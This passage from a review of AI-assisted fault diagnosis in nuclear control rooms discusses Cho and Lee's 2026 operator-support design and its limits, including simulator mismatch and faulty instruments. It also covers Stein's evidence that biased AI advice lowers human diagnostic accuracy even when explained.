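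### Diagnosis by trained models

Recent work often replaces hand-written rules with models that learn to recognise faults from examples. Cho and Lee, at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea, accept that such models already classify predefined faults well, and ask what the operator should see. Their 2026 design displays the candidate diagnoses, the reasons for each, a check on whether the signals are valid, and the "trip margin time", an estimate of the time left before the plant shuts down automatically. It is meant to help the crew choose the right abnormal procedure, the task that symptom-based procedures left open.

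Most of the obstacles that Cho and Lee name are old. Events outside the training data resemble the unmodelled faults that defeated disturbance analysis, and faulty instruments are still a problem. Cho and Lee also think that developers will have to build trust slowly. They present a design but no trial of whether operators choose procedures more accurately with it.

Differences between the simulator and the plant are a bigger problem for these models than they were for rule-based programs. Serious faults are rare, so developers train the models on simulated ones, and a model may learn features of the simulator that the real plant lacks. The Ohio State group ran a similar risk, but an engineer could read its program's rules and spot an implausible one. Ulrich and colleagues also mention the cyber-security risks of digital control systems, which hardly concerned designers in the 1980s.

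The rule-based systems were attractive partly because they showed operators the reasons for a diagnosis, and Cho and Lee rely on such explanations too. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) gives grounds for caution. It concerns engineers who review safety documents with the help of AI, but much of its evidence comes from medicine and aviation. In a large randomized study, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Biased advice with an explanation still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement over biased advice alone.

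Taken at face value, these figures mean an aid would do net harm if its advice were bad in more than about a fifth to a quarter of cases. A good diagnostic model should do much better than that on familiar faults, but in a control room the bad advice would probably be concentrated in unfamiliar events, where the crew most needs help. Stein also cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that an automated system had failed to flag, so a larger crew may not provide the missing check. Exposing people to deliberate automation failures during training reduces such errors more than warning them that the automation can fail, but does not eliminate them.
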